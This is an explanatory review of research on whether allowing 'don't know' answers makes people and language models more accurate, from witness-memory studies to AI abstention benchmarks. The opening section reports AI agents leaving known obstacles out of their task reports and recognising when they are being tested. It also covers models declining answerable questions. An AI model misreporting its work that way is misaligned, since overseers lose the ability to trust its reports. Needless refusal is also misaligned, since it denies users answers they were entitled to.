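Agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves and then report what they did, can also mislead by leaving things out. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found both models behaved much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. An obstacle might be a missing file that kept the agent from finishing part of the job.

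These omissions probably do not count as confabulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, covers them under the heading "Blocker Deception", and confabulation by definition involves no intent to deceive. Whether or not a model can have intentions, an agent that has found a file missing already has the relevant fact and only needs to mention it.

This probably makes omissions easier to fix with an instruction than invented facts. Late warnings seem to help people most when they still remember something they can check against. An agent can check its record of its own work, but a model asked about an obscure person's birthday may have no such record. Even if an instruction to report every obstacle worked well, that would be only weak evidence that an instruction not to invent birthdays would work too.

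Tests of such an instruction on GPT-6.2 Astra may also overstate how much it helps. OpenAI found that this model showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being evaluated, and a model that recognises a test might follow an honesty instruction more carefully there than in ordinary work.

### Does a ban backfire?

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, and a chatbot doesn't normally treat a command as just another topic. Some people still worry that telling a model not to make things up will make it do so more. A language model continues from whatever text it receives, so a mention of making things up might prompt it to do so. Something similar happens in people. When the psychologist Daniel Wegner asked people in the 1980s not to think of a white bear, they kept thinking of it.

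Varshney and colleagues found that language models have trouble with negation. This makes the worry more plausible, because a model that overlooked the "not" in "do not make things up" would be left with an instruction to make things up. The researchers gave models keywords such as "The African Renaissance Monument, Senegal, tallest statue, not" and asked for a fact. A model could have truthfully written that the statue is the tallest in Africa but not in the world. Instead, the models tended to just join the words together, and 72% to 73% of their sentences were false. On multiple-choice questions such as which countries have *not* hosted the Winter Olympics, Vicuna scored 54%, when ticking every option would have scored 51%.

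That is far from showing that it happens, because the models were small and old, and the negation was in the facts they had to state, not in a rule about how to behave. The caution that Varshney and colleagues tested contains no negation, so its success doesn't show whether it happens either.

*HACK* (2025) examines errors that models make even though they have the knowledge to answer correctly. To produce these errors, it changes the prompt in several ways, including deliberate typos, personas and "truthful instructions". This does not show that such instructions backfire, because an instruction can cause some errors and still reduce the total. Suppose that adding an instruction to 100 questions turns five right answers into wrong ones and eight wrong answers into right ones. A researcher looking only for errors that the instruction caused would find five, although the model now makes three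 fewer mistakes overall. To show that an instruction backfires, researchers would have to count the changes in both directions.

A simple, direct test would ask the same model the same questions with no added instruction, with "do not make things up", and with a positive instruction such as "state only what you know to be true". If naming the forbidden act made errors more likely, the ban would produce more errors than the positive instruction, and perhaps more than no instruction. If both instructions reduced errors equally, the choice of words would matter little. The test should include questions the model can answer, because a ban could also reduce errors by making the model answer more vaguely or decline more often, and an error count would not show either change.

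## Does permission to say "don't know" make people more accurate?

When people are allowed to say "don't know", the answers they give are usually more accurate, but they also withhold some correct ones. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which permission does little to change. Witnesses, especially children, often answer even when they are allowed not to.

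### How people decide whether to answer

In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, people give their best candidate answer only if their confidence in it meets their report criterion. The best criterion depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and "don't know" scores nothing. An answer with probability p of being right earns p − L(1 − p) points on average, so giving it is better than saying "don't know" only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the reward and the penalty are equal, the best criterion is 50%. If a wrong answer loses ten times as many points as a right one earns, it is 10/11, or about 91%. Witnesses rarely hear explicit point values, so they have to infer the stakes from the situation.

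An interviewer who demands an answer to every question in effect sets the criterion at zero. Permission to say "don't know" lets people raise it, but it shouldn't change what they find when they search their memories. Koriat and Goldsmith found support for this when they gave students the same questions twice, once with permission to skip and once without. Only about 1% of the answers changed, and they were as likely to get worse as better.

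### What permission gains and what it costs

In the first of these experiments, 71 students at the University of Haifa took a 60-question general-knowledge test. Some wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. In the first round, they had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. In the second, they could skip questions. About half the students earned one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer. The rest earned the same amount for right answers but lost ten shekels for each wrong one.

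| Condition | Own answers: accuracy of answers given | Own answers: right, as a share of all questions | Five options: accuracy of answers given | Five options: right, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 47% | 47% | 64% | 64% |
| Could skip, equal penalty | 76% | 38% | 84% | 47% |
| Could skip, tenfold penalty | 88% | 39% | 91% | 44% |

With the equal penalty, students who wrote their own answers avoided nearly five errors for each right answer they lost, while students who chose from five options avoided fewer than two. One reason is that the first group had better discrimination, with a correlation between confidence and correctness of 0.87, compared with 0.68 for multiple choice. Another reason is that a pure guess among five options is right one time in five, so withholding guesses loses some right answers.

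The table seems to show that the tenfold penalty did not reduce the number of correct answers among students who wrote their own, but the students who faced it had done better from the start. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this and combined the two types of test, the tenfold penalty raised accuracy from 81% to 89% and lowered the share of all questions answered correctly from 45% to 39%. Students lost roughly one right answer for each error they avoided. As in the example of 100 questions, each further step of caution meant losing more right answers per error avoided.

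Students needed to be surer before answering when the penalty was larger, though they adjusted less than the payments justified. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated that students answered when they were at least 61% sure under the equal penalty and 84% sure under the tenfold one, whereas the ideal figures were 50% and 91%. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, a single wrong answer forfeited all of a participant's winnings, and a quarter of the participants under that rule made no errors.

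### When people can't tell which answers are wrong

Permission to say "don't know" helps much less with questions that mislead people. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students both ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as "What is the capital of Australia?" Many people confidently answer Sydney, but the capital is Canberra.

On ordinary questions, permission to skip raised the accuracy of the answers students gave from 28% to 75%, but lowered the share of all questions they answered correctly from 28% to 22%. On deceptive questions, accuracy rose only from 12% to 21%, so nearly four out of five of the answers they still gave were wrong. The share of all deceptive questions answered correctly fell by about a third, from 12% to 8%.

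The deceptive questions were also harder, but difficulty doesn't explain the result. Koriat and Goldsmith put together a set of non-deceptive questions that were about as hard. Students got 11% of these right when they had to answer, and permission to say "don't know" raised their accuracy to 63%.

When students could skip deceptive questions, they answered about a third of them, so their errors fell from 88 per 100 questions to fewer than 30. The answers they did give were only slightly more likely to be correct.

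The students used about the same criterion for both kinds of question, so they weren't being careless. But their confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right on deceptive questions, where the correlation between confidence and correctness was 0.26, compared with 0.90 for ordinary ones. Koriat and Goldsmith argue that people can't check directly whether a memory is correct, so they rely on how sure they feel. If people felt surer of their wrong answers than of their right ones, permission to skip would make them less accurate.

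Koriat and Goldsmith cite evidence that people with frontal lobe damage or Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder often linked to alcohol misuse, can be poor at judging their own memories. Henry, the confabulating patient who thought he had been married for 4 months, had frontal lobe damage. Koriat and Goldsmith's model implies that permission to say "don't know" would help such patients less than it helps healthy people.

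### Answering more vaguely

People can make a doubtful answer less precise instead of withholding it. In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) asked 40 students questions with numerical answers, such as when the Berlin Wall fell. Students had to answer each question both precisely (within a 2-year range, for example) and coarsely (within a 10-year range). They then chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee.

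The precise answers were right 32% of the time and the coarse ones 75%. Students chose the precise version for 41% of the questions, and overall the answers they chose were right 59% of the time. They gave up some accuracy to be more informative, but they didn't choose at random. The precise version was right 50% of the time when they chose it and only 21% of the time when they chose the coarse one instead.

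Vague answers can hide forgetting. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study by Ronald Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery either soon afterwards or 40 days later. The early and late reports were both about 90% accurate and contained the same number of statements, but the late ones were less precise. A researcher who measured only accuracy and the number of statements would have concluded that people had forgotten nothing.

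People are willing to be vague only up to a point. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008), in *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, discuss an experiment in which people had to give ranges wide enough to be right 95% of the time. Only 47% of the ranges contained the true figure, and the ranges would have needed to be 17 times wider to reach 95%. Overconfidence probably explains part of this gap. But someone who has no idea when Disney released *Snow White* may also feel that "between 1880 and 1970" is too silly to say, and give a narrower range without believing it.

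Ackerman and Goldsmith found that people often gave answers more precise than their confidence justified, particularly when they knew little. Answering "don't know" lets people avoid both false claims and absurdly vague ones, so permission to say it may matter most for those with the least knowledge.

### Adult witnesses

A police interviewer who didn't see the crime sometimes asks about things that never happened or that the witness couldn't have seen. Adults often answer such questions if they sound plausible. In a survey reported in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986) asked people about three nonexistent public issues, and a substantial number offered an opinion. The researchers blamed much of this on how interviewers asked the questions and handled "don't know" replies.

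Encouraging witnesses to say "don't know" reduces their errors. In 2013, Alan Scoboria and Stephanie Fisico interviewed students about a film of a mock crime. They encouraged some students to say "don't know", discouraged others and gave the rest no instruction. The encouraged students made the fewest errors. They also said "don't know" more often, both to unanswerable questions and to questions that the film answered. Some of the extra "don't know" replies to answerable questions may have replaced errors, but others may have replaced correct answers.

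A "don't know" can also hide something the witness knows. A witness who says she doesn't know what was written on a robber's hat may have forgotten, or she may clearly remember that he wasn't wearing one. Scoboria, Mazzoni and Kirsch (2008), in *"Don't know" responding to answerable and unanswerable questions*, distinguish these meanings, and the second is much more useful to a detective. Fisico (2009), in *The effects of interviewer instructions and interviewee motivation*, tested the effect of asking witnesses to clarify their "don't know" replies. Accuracy rose on unanswerable questions but fell on answerable ones. Clarification seems to draw out some statements that a thing wasn't there, but also some wrong answers that the witness had been right to withhold.

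Permission may work better when witnesses also learn how to judge their answers. In *Improving Responding to Questioning Using a Brief Retrieval Training*, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) showed 54 students a five-minute film of a burglary. They then asked 10 questions that the film answered and 10 that it didn't, such as where the robbers said they were going. All the students had permission to say "don't know". Half also received two to four minutes of training, in which they practised pausing before answering, looking for more than one possible answer, considering where each came from and asking whether the best was good enough.

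Trained students made fewer errors on unanswerable questions and more often said that the thing asked about hadn't been in the film. The differences were moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations. Trained students attempted as many questions as the others and did no worse on the answerable ones, so the training appears to have improved their ability to tell which questions were answerable instead of just making them more cautious.

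The training might have worked simply by alerting students that some questions had no answer. To check this, Scoboria and colleagues ran a second study with 50 students and told half of them only that some questions might be unanswerable. The warned students answered fewer unanswerable questions, and possibly fewer answerable ones too, but the answers they gave were no more trustworthy. The two studies were small and didn't directly compare training with a warning, but the results fit Koriat and Goldsmith's model, in which requiring more confidence before answering can't make up for poor judgement about whether one's answers are right.

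### Is it enough to state the rule?

Interviewers often begin with "ground rules", which tell witnesses that they may say "I don't know" or "I don't understand" and should correct the interviewer's mistakes. *Practicing ground rule instructions assists adults in reporting experienced events* (Earhart, Brubacher and colleagues, 2024) compared stating these rules with practising them. The researchers interviewed 117 adults about an important event in their own lives, such as a wedding or a funeral. One group heard no rules, a second heard the rules, and a third heard the rules and answered practice questions such as "What did you have for lunch on October 8, 2012?" During the interview, the interviewer deliberately used obscure words and got details wrong.

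People who had practised objected to 66% of these faulty questions, people who had only heard the rules objected to 57%, and people who had heard no rules objected to 46%. The difference between practice and no rules was statistically significant, but the group that only heard the rules didn't differ significantly from either. Stating the rules may still have helped a little, since that group's rate was about halfway between the other two.

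Stating the rules barely increased "don't know" replies. People gave an average of 0.68 if they heard no rules, 0.74 if they only heard the rules, and 1.15 if they practised. Earhart and colleagues couldn't check what had happened at the events, so we don't know how many of the extra replies replaced errors rather than correct answers.

One explanation is that people don't pay much attention to the rules. At the end of the interview, only 48% of those who had been given the "don't know" rule could recall it, and people who had practised tended to recall more rules. But people who recalled the "don't know" rule didn't use it more than those who had forgotten it, so practice probably does more than help people remember the rules.

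People who use the rules better also don't necessarily give more accurate accounts. In a similar study from 2020, adults described a film, and practice helped them reject faulty yes-or-no and either-or questions but didn't change their overall accuracy, which was already about 90%. The interviewers asked few bad questions, and practice might make more difference in police interviews, which often contain many.

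### Children

Children have more reason than adults to think they must answer a question. Adults often test children by asking questions they can already answer themselves, such as what colour daddy's shoes are. Malloy (2015), in *Children's requests for clarification in investigative interviews about suspected sexual abuse*, notes that even three-year-olds understand that an adult who asks a question expects a reply. Children may also feel uncomfortable correcting an adult.

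Either-or questions are especially risky with children. If an interviewer asks whether a car was red or blue and it was green, the child has to reject both options. *The Effect of a Something Else* (2022) reviews evidence that children find this difficult and generally don't say "don't know" even when an interviewer has told them they may.

Results are more encouraging in experiments than in real interviews. According to *An Examination of "Don't Know" Responses in Forensic Interviews with Children* (2014), children in most experiments say "I don't know" more often when they are encouraged to do so when appropriate. But the same researchers also studied transcripts of 76 interviews with children who may have been abused, and *The Effect of a Something Else* cites this work as evidence that the instruction isn't enough. Describing abuse to a stranger puts a child under more pressure than answering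 questions about a film in an experiment.

Practice seems to help children as well as adults. Earhart and colleagues cite research in which practice questions made ground rules more effective for children, and note that practice also lets the interviewer check whether a child has understood the rule.

More "don't know" replies are an improvement only if children give them to questions they can't answer. *Don't know responding in young maltreated children* (McWilliams, Williams and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies of maltreated children aged four to seven. The researchers expected children to guess more on questions about colours and numbers, probably because a child who never noticed the colour of a car can still name a colour. Palo Alto University's *Color coding, numbering, and “Wh”- questions in child interviews*, a summary of the work for practitioners, warns that it is difficult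 to improve children's performance by encouraging "don't know" replies. So an interviewer who hears more of these replies can't assume that they are replacing only guesses, and not correct answers.

### When witnesses have to answer

Some interviewers insist on an answer instead of allowing "don't know." In 1998, Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza showed children and students nine minutes of a film and then asked questions about it, including some about things that never happened. They told one group to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and the other to answer only when certain. Later, both groups had to say which details they had seen in the film, and some of those who had been forced to answer remembered seeing details they had made up.

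Psychologists call this the forced confabulation effect. The name is slightly misleading, because people forced to invent an answer often know they are guessing. They confabulate in the ordinary sense only when they later come to believe the answer.

*Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. Being forced to answer increased false memories by 0.61 standard deviations on average (95% interval 0.21 to 1.00). About two times out of three, a randomly chosen person who had been forced to answer would have more false memories than a randomly chosen person who hadn't. But the results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find no effect or the reverse. Seven other eligible studies, including Ackil and Zaragoza's, didn't supply enough data to include.

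People can also come to remember whole events that they were forced to invent. In one experiment, participants saw a camp counsellor fall over. An interviewer then told some of them that a prank had caused the fall and made them describe it. After a week, they showed little reliable sign of false memories, but after eight weeks, participants remembered the pranks they had made up, including some who had earlier rejected them. Other studies found that inventions lasted longer, and people were more confident in them, if the interviewer had said something like "That's right."

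It is less clear that the forcing itself causes the errors. Asking what logo was on a suspect's shirt implies that there was a logo, so the question is a form of misinformation. In two studies, even people who had not been forced to answer were more likely to accept details they had already been asked about than new ones. Riesthuis and colleagues found an effect of 1.12 standard deviations when researchers compared forced answers with other items for the same people, but only 0.32, which was not statistically significant, when researchers compared separate groups. Permission to say "don't know" would not remove the suggestion in the question.

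In some of the experiments, one group had to invent answers while another could say "don't know". People in the second group who answered anyway were later more likely than the first group to repeat their invented answers, by 0.36 standard deviations. This doesn't show that permission is harmful, because the comparison left out everyone who said "don't know", and Riesthuis and colleagues point out that the rest may have sincerely believed their answers. Permission lets witnesses discard answers they know are guesses, but it can't help them with false answers they already believe.

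## Does permission to say "I don't know" make language models more accurate?

When a language model is allowed to say "I don't know", the answers it still gives are usually more accurate. Permission works best when the prompt shows that a question has no answer, for example because a document lacks the relevant fact, and when the instruction describes such cases. On questions that do have an answer, a model may use the permission to avoid difficult reasoning, and lose more right answers than wrong ones.

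### Questions that have no answer

If a pet owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight, a good reply asks for the weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some concern the future, such as who will host the 2050 Olympics. Others rest on a false premise, call for an opinion, leave out a necessary detail or depend on recent news. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, to detect models that decline to answer too often.

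Kirichenko and colleagues counted a reply as an abstention if it expressed uncertainty, asked for clarification or corrected a false premise in the question. They used a small language model to classify the replies, and its labels matched those of human judges on 88% of a sample. Of the 20 models tested, the best declined 71% of the unanswerable questions on average. Size made little difference. Versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters declined 66%, 64% and 68%, respectively.

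Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, did worse. The researchers compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from. One declined 46% of unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for its original model, and the other declined 43%, compared with 71%. The average drop was 24 percentage points, although both reasoning models were better at answerable questions. One question asked how fast a ladder was sliding down a wall but gave neither the ladder's length nor the speed of its base. The model wrote several times in its working that the length was missing, tried various lengths, and then chose a definite answer from the multiple-choice list.

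These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions. The reasoning versions showed a larger gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained. They also wrote at least as much reasoning for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones.

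### Telling models to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues then tried a system prompt that told models to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was nonsensical, underspecified or based on a wrong assumption. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, and the researchers found no significant drop in how often the models answered when they should. Because the prompt also described the problems in the benchmark, we can't attribute the result to permission to say "I don't know" alone.

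The finding about warranted answers rests on precision, the share of abstentions that were justified, which doesn't show how many answerable questions a model declined. That number can be worked out from *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, in which Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark with and without an instruction to abstain. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, before and after training in mathematics.

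| Qwen3-14B | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, no instruction | 39% | 3.5% | 1.5 |
| Before training, told to abstain | 60% | 8.8% | 1.6 |
| After training, no instruction | 45% | 3.1% | 1.8 |
| After training, told to abstain | 50% | 3.6% | 1.8 |

Before training, the instruction lowered precision only from 91% to 86%, but the model declined 2.5 times as many answerable questions. The instruction mainly made the model more likely to decline and barely changed its ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones (d′).

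That was a worthwhile tradeoff on this benchmark, where about 47% of the questions had no answer. If only 5% of a user's questions were unanswerable, the same instruction would add about one justified abstention and five unjustified ones per 100 questions. Some of the five withheld answers would have been wrong anyway, but probably not most of them if the questions were easy.

Training in mathematics also weakened the instruction's effect: it raised justified abstentions by 5 percentage points with the training, compared with 21 without it. Developers train many current models similarly, so results from models without such training may overstate how much a prompt can help.

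### An instruction compared with an outside check

A developer can have a separate program block a model's doubtful answers instead of asking the model to judge them itself. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* compared such a program (a "gate"), an instruction to abstain when evidence was insufficient, and the two together. The test had 50 questions, most of which came with a short text. Ten were answerable. In the other 40, the text lacked the answer, two sources contradicted each other, or the user demanded a confident answer to an unanswerable question.

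The gate sent the model the same question three times and then in different words. It measured how well the replies agreed and how many of their words appeared in the text, and blocked the answer if the combined score was too low. The table shows the share of all questions on which each model made an error, nearly always by answering when it should have abstained.

| Model | No instruction or gate | Instruction | Gate | Both |
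|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

The instruction made the models answer less often, but it also made their answers more accurate. Without it, GPT-4o answered 25 questions and got 10 right. With it, GPT-4o answered nine and got all of them right. If it had dropped 16 answers at random, only three or four of the remaining nine would have been right on average. Under the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each declined one of the ten answerable questions. With so few of these questions, the true rate of declining them could be much lower or higher.

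The gate never blocked a good answer, but it failed on contradictory sources. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answered seven of those ten questions, because a model that picks the same source every time gives consistent answers whose words appear in the text. These two models made no errors with the instruction alone, so their results don't support the paper's claim that near-zero error requires both methods. Adding the gate removed one error from GPT-3.5-turbo, and the combined system needed about 22 model calls per question.

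A second test asked 100 general questions with no accompanying text and counted every answer as an error. Under the instruction, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini declined all 100, and GPT-3.5-turbo declined 62. A program that always replied "I don't know" would get a perfect score, so this test measures whether models follow the instruction, not how well they judge when to answer.

### An extra option on logic puzzles

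A test of permission also needs questions that the model can answer. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each puzzle gives some facts and a hypothesis, which is true in half of the puzzles and false in the other half. The models first chose between "True" and "False", and then did the puzzles with "Unknown" as a third option. The first two rows of the table show the averages per 100 puzzles, and the last row shows what would happen if the models skipped the same number at random.

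| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 79.3 | 20.7 | 0 | 79% |
| "Unknown" added | 59.5 | 6.0 | 34.5 | 91% |
| Random skipping | 51.9 | 13.6 | 34.5 | 79% |

Ling and colleagues emphasise the 19.8-point fall in right answers, which they call "abstention inflation". Errors also fell, by 14.7 points, and the remaining answers were more reliable. The models were somewhat selective about which questions they declined, but the option is worthwhile only if an error does at least 1.35 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

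Adding an "Unknown" option to four-option exam questions lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, because the models hardly ever chose it. They also gave wrong answers when they could have declined. On one set of reasoning questions with the option available, GPT-5.4-nano answered 44% incorrectly and declined only 6%.

One possible reason is that the instructions differed. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to the logic puzzles, they also changed the task from deciding whether the hypothesis was "true or false" to deciding whether it was "true, false, or undetermined". The instructions for the four-option questions stayed the same and never suggested that a question might lack an answer. An extra answer option may not work as permission unless the prompt also indicates that it could be the right choice.

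The exact figures may not hold for the public versions of these models. Ling and colleagues used copies that a partner company ran on its own computers, and they report that these copies performed very differently from the public versions.

### What the controls rule out

The researchers ran several further tests to find out why the models chose "Unknown" so often:

- **Format.** Labelling the three options A, B and C changed the abstention rate by 1.7 points on average. The letters on the exam questions therefore don't explain why models declined so few of them.
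- **Position and chance.** Moving "Unknown" to first or second place made at most 4.1 points of difference. When the researchers repeated the puzzles that models had declined, the models declined 66% of them three more times in a row, compared with the 8% one would expect from chance.
- **Indiscriminate use.** On 600 other puzzles whose facts really didn't settle the matter, the models chose "Unknown" 85% of the time, so they weren't choosing it blindly.
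- **The word itself.** "Triangular" and "Cerulean" drew nearly as many choices as "Unknown", with a difference of at most 6.2 points.

Ling and colleagues conclude from the last test that the extra option triggers abstention, whatever its wording. But they still asked the models whether the hypothesis was true, false or undetermined, and "Cerulean" was the only option that could mean "undetermined". One model wrote that it would choose the word "as a placeholder for uncertainty". The test rules out a special reaction to the word "Unknown", but the models may still have been responding to the idea of an undetermined answer. To rule that out, the researchers would also have to remove "undetermined" from the instructions.

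The researchers also tested whether the models could have solved the puzzles they declined, by asking again without the third option. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. If the models solved some of these puzzles and guessed at random on the rest, they solved about a third.

This is probably an overestimate. The follow-up message gave the models a second attempt, told them to pay more attention and assured them that the puzzle could be solved by reasoning, all of which could have helped them. The first table of results suggests a lower figure. The models declined 34.5 of every 100 puzzles and gave 19.8 fewer right answers. If the option to decline didn't change their other answers, they had originally got about 57% of the declined puzzles right. By the same coin-flip reasoning, they knew the answers to about 15% of the declined puzzles and had been guessing on the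 rest.

### Looking inside the model

Ling and colleagues believe that models work out the right answer and then override it at the last stage. To test this, they examined three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model that passes text through a series of layers before producing each word. A method called the logit lens converts the model's state after each layer into the probabilities the model would give to the next word if it stopped at that layer.

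When "Unknown" was one of the options, its probability rose sharply only in the last eight of 33 layers. It rose there by an average of 13.9 (on a logarithmic scale) in the version trained on example conversations, 4.7 in the version without such training and 0.6 in a version trained only by reinforcement learning. This suggests that models learn much of this habit from example conversations, in which declining may be equally approved of whether the question was impossible or merely hard. Results from Google's Gemma models are partly consistent with this. Training to follow instructions increased abstention in the small models but made little difference in those with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

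The evidence for an override is weaker. Any model should give "Unknown" a higher probability once the prompt lists it as a permitted answer, and the researchers didn't test whether the middle layers contained the correct "True" or "False". They did examine the written reasoning on declined puzzles. About 41% of it pointed to the right answer and 37% to the wrong one, which is no better than an even split.

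Their examples suggest a simpler explanation, that the option lets a model stop early. In one puzzle, GPT-5.4-nano had to link five facts to show that "Kendra is presidential". With two answer options, it found all five. With "Unknown" as a third option, it wrote that no single fact stated one of the steps it needed, and stopped without trying to derive that step from the others.

### A hard puzzle and a missing fact

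Permission to say "I don't know" can do more harm on logic puzzles than on questions of fact. The facts in a logic puzzle are all in the prompt, so a model that keeps working may reach the answer, but more work won't supply an obscure person's birthday if the model never learned it.

"Unknown" as the answer to a puzzle also means something different from "I don't know" as the answer to a factual question. It means that the puzzle's facts don't settle the question, which is false if the puzzle is solvable. "I don't know" in reply to a question about someone's birthday is a claim about the model, and it can be true even though the birthday is on record. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "unknown", the models' explanations attributed the choice to the puzzle rather than to their own ability at least 94.6% of the time. The researchers treat this as a failure of self-knowledge,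 but the explanations also match what "undetermined" meant in the prompt.

For both reasons, the 19.8-point loss is a poor guide to how large the loss would be on factual questions if a model were told to "say you don't know if unsure." A fair test would use factual questions and report coverage as well as errors.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of choosing which factual answers to withhold while keeping the number withheld the same. When the choice was based on the probability the model gave to its own words, 59% of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with 85% when it was based on semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies between repeated answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate program to select answers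 from Qwen3-14B. On one set of trivia questions, the program raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. Greater caution alone couldn't have done both. On another set, however, it scored worse than a program that declined every question. These methods show that the choice of which answers to withhold can be improved, but neither relies on simply giving the model permission to say "I don't know".

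### When every listed answer is wrong

The wording of the permission matters most when a model is confident in an answer but can't give it. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. Models could choose one of the remaining options or reply "ABSTAIN". Every prompt included the scoring: four points for a right answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining.

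The researchers compared three instructions. One told the model only that it could abstain and should maximise its expected score. Another told it to abstain if unsure, and the third told it to abstain if none of the choices was correct. The table shows how often models chose a wrong option, counting only questions they had answered correctly all three times when the right option was included.

| Model | Maximise score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if no choice is correct |
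|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 24% | 22% | 13% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23% | 21% | 16% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41% | 48% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 31% | 33% | 9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 22% | 23% | 14% |

The instruction "If you are unsure" was no more effective overall than the scoring rule alone. It reduced errors in three models and increased them in the other three. The instruction that named the actual problem reduced errors in all six models. Specific warnings about word lists likewise helped people more than a general instruction to be careful.

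In the examples that Kim and Jung give, GPT-5-mini chose wrong answers even though the prompt told it to abstain if no choice was correct. Uncertainty wasn't the main problem. The model correctly calculated the sum of a series as about 1.582, found that this wasn't on the list and chose 1.618 as the closest option. In another question, it worked out that the answer was 3, found that 3 was missing and chose 6, the answer to a related problem that it assumed was intended.

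Choosing an option can be reasonable under the scoring rule alone. A right answer gains four points and a wrong one loses one, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 20%. A model might assign at least that probability to a misprint in the list. The explicit instruction makes such guesses harder to defend.

Even with that instruction, GPT-5 chose a wrong option on 10% of the questions it could reliably solve, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19%. GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42% of a smaller set of questions from many subjects. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) also removed the right option and told eleven models they could answer "none", but they still gave a false answer 12% to 98% of the time.

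Kim and Jung allowed models to abstain only when the right option was missing, so a model that always abstained would have scored perfectly. Their experiment therefore can't show how often the better instruction makes models abstain when they would otherwise have answered correctly. Giving the same instruction with the right option present would show this.

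## Do models weigh the cost of an error when the prompt states it?

Most models give little weight to a stated penalty for errors. Stating one often makes a model abstain somewhat more, but raising it usually changes little. Wording that offers a way to decline has a much larger effect. The main exception is a test in which four leading models abstained more as the penalty rose, though they still made too many errors to benefit from answering.

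### Why models guess

The idea of stating the penalty comes from a theory of why models confabulate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that errors first arise while a model learns from text, and persist because of how developers test models. *Nature* published a later version of the paper in 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

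Unlike some facts, birthdays don't follow a pattern that a model can learn. If a person's birthday occurs only once in the training text, little distinguishes the true date from the other 364. The number of such facts also indicates how many errors to expect. Alan Turing showed that the share of observations occurring exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new. By this reasoning, if 20% of birthdays in the training text occur just once, a model that has learned only from that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

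*Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes an example about co-author Adam Kalai's birthday. The prompt asked for the date and added, "If you know, just respond with DD-MM", but didn't say what to reply otherwise. In three attempts, an open model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Models make similar errors with rare abbreviations. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) describe asking Claude Sonnet 4 what "PGGB" stands for. One of its suggestions was the "Post Graduate Guidance Bureau", which doesn't exist.

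OpenAI's summary, also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, notes that a model could avoid these errors by abstaining. But most tests of models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with even a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. If developers choose training methods that raise test scores, they will tend to choose ones that make models guess.

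In the *Nature* article, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% of questions right and 20.8% wrong without an instruction to guess. When told to guess, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. It gained about one right answer for every ten extra errors, and the accuracy of the answers it gave fell from 43% to 22%. A ranking that counted only right answers would still place the model higher when it was told to guess.

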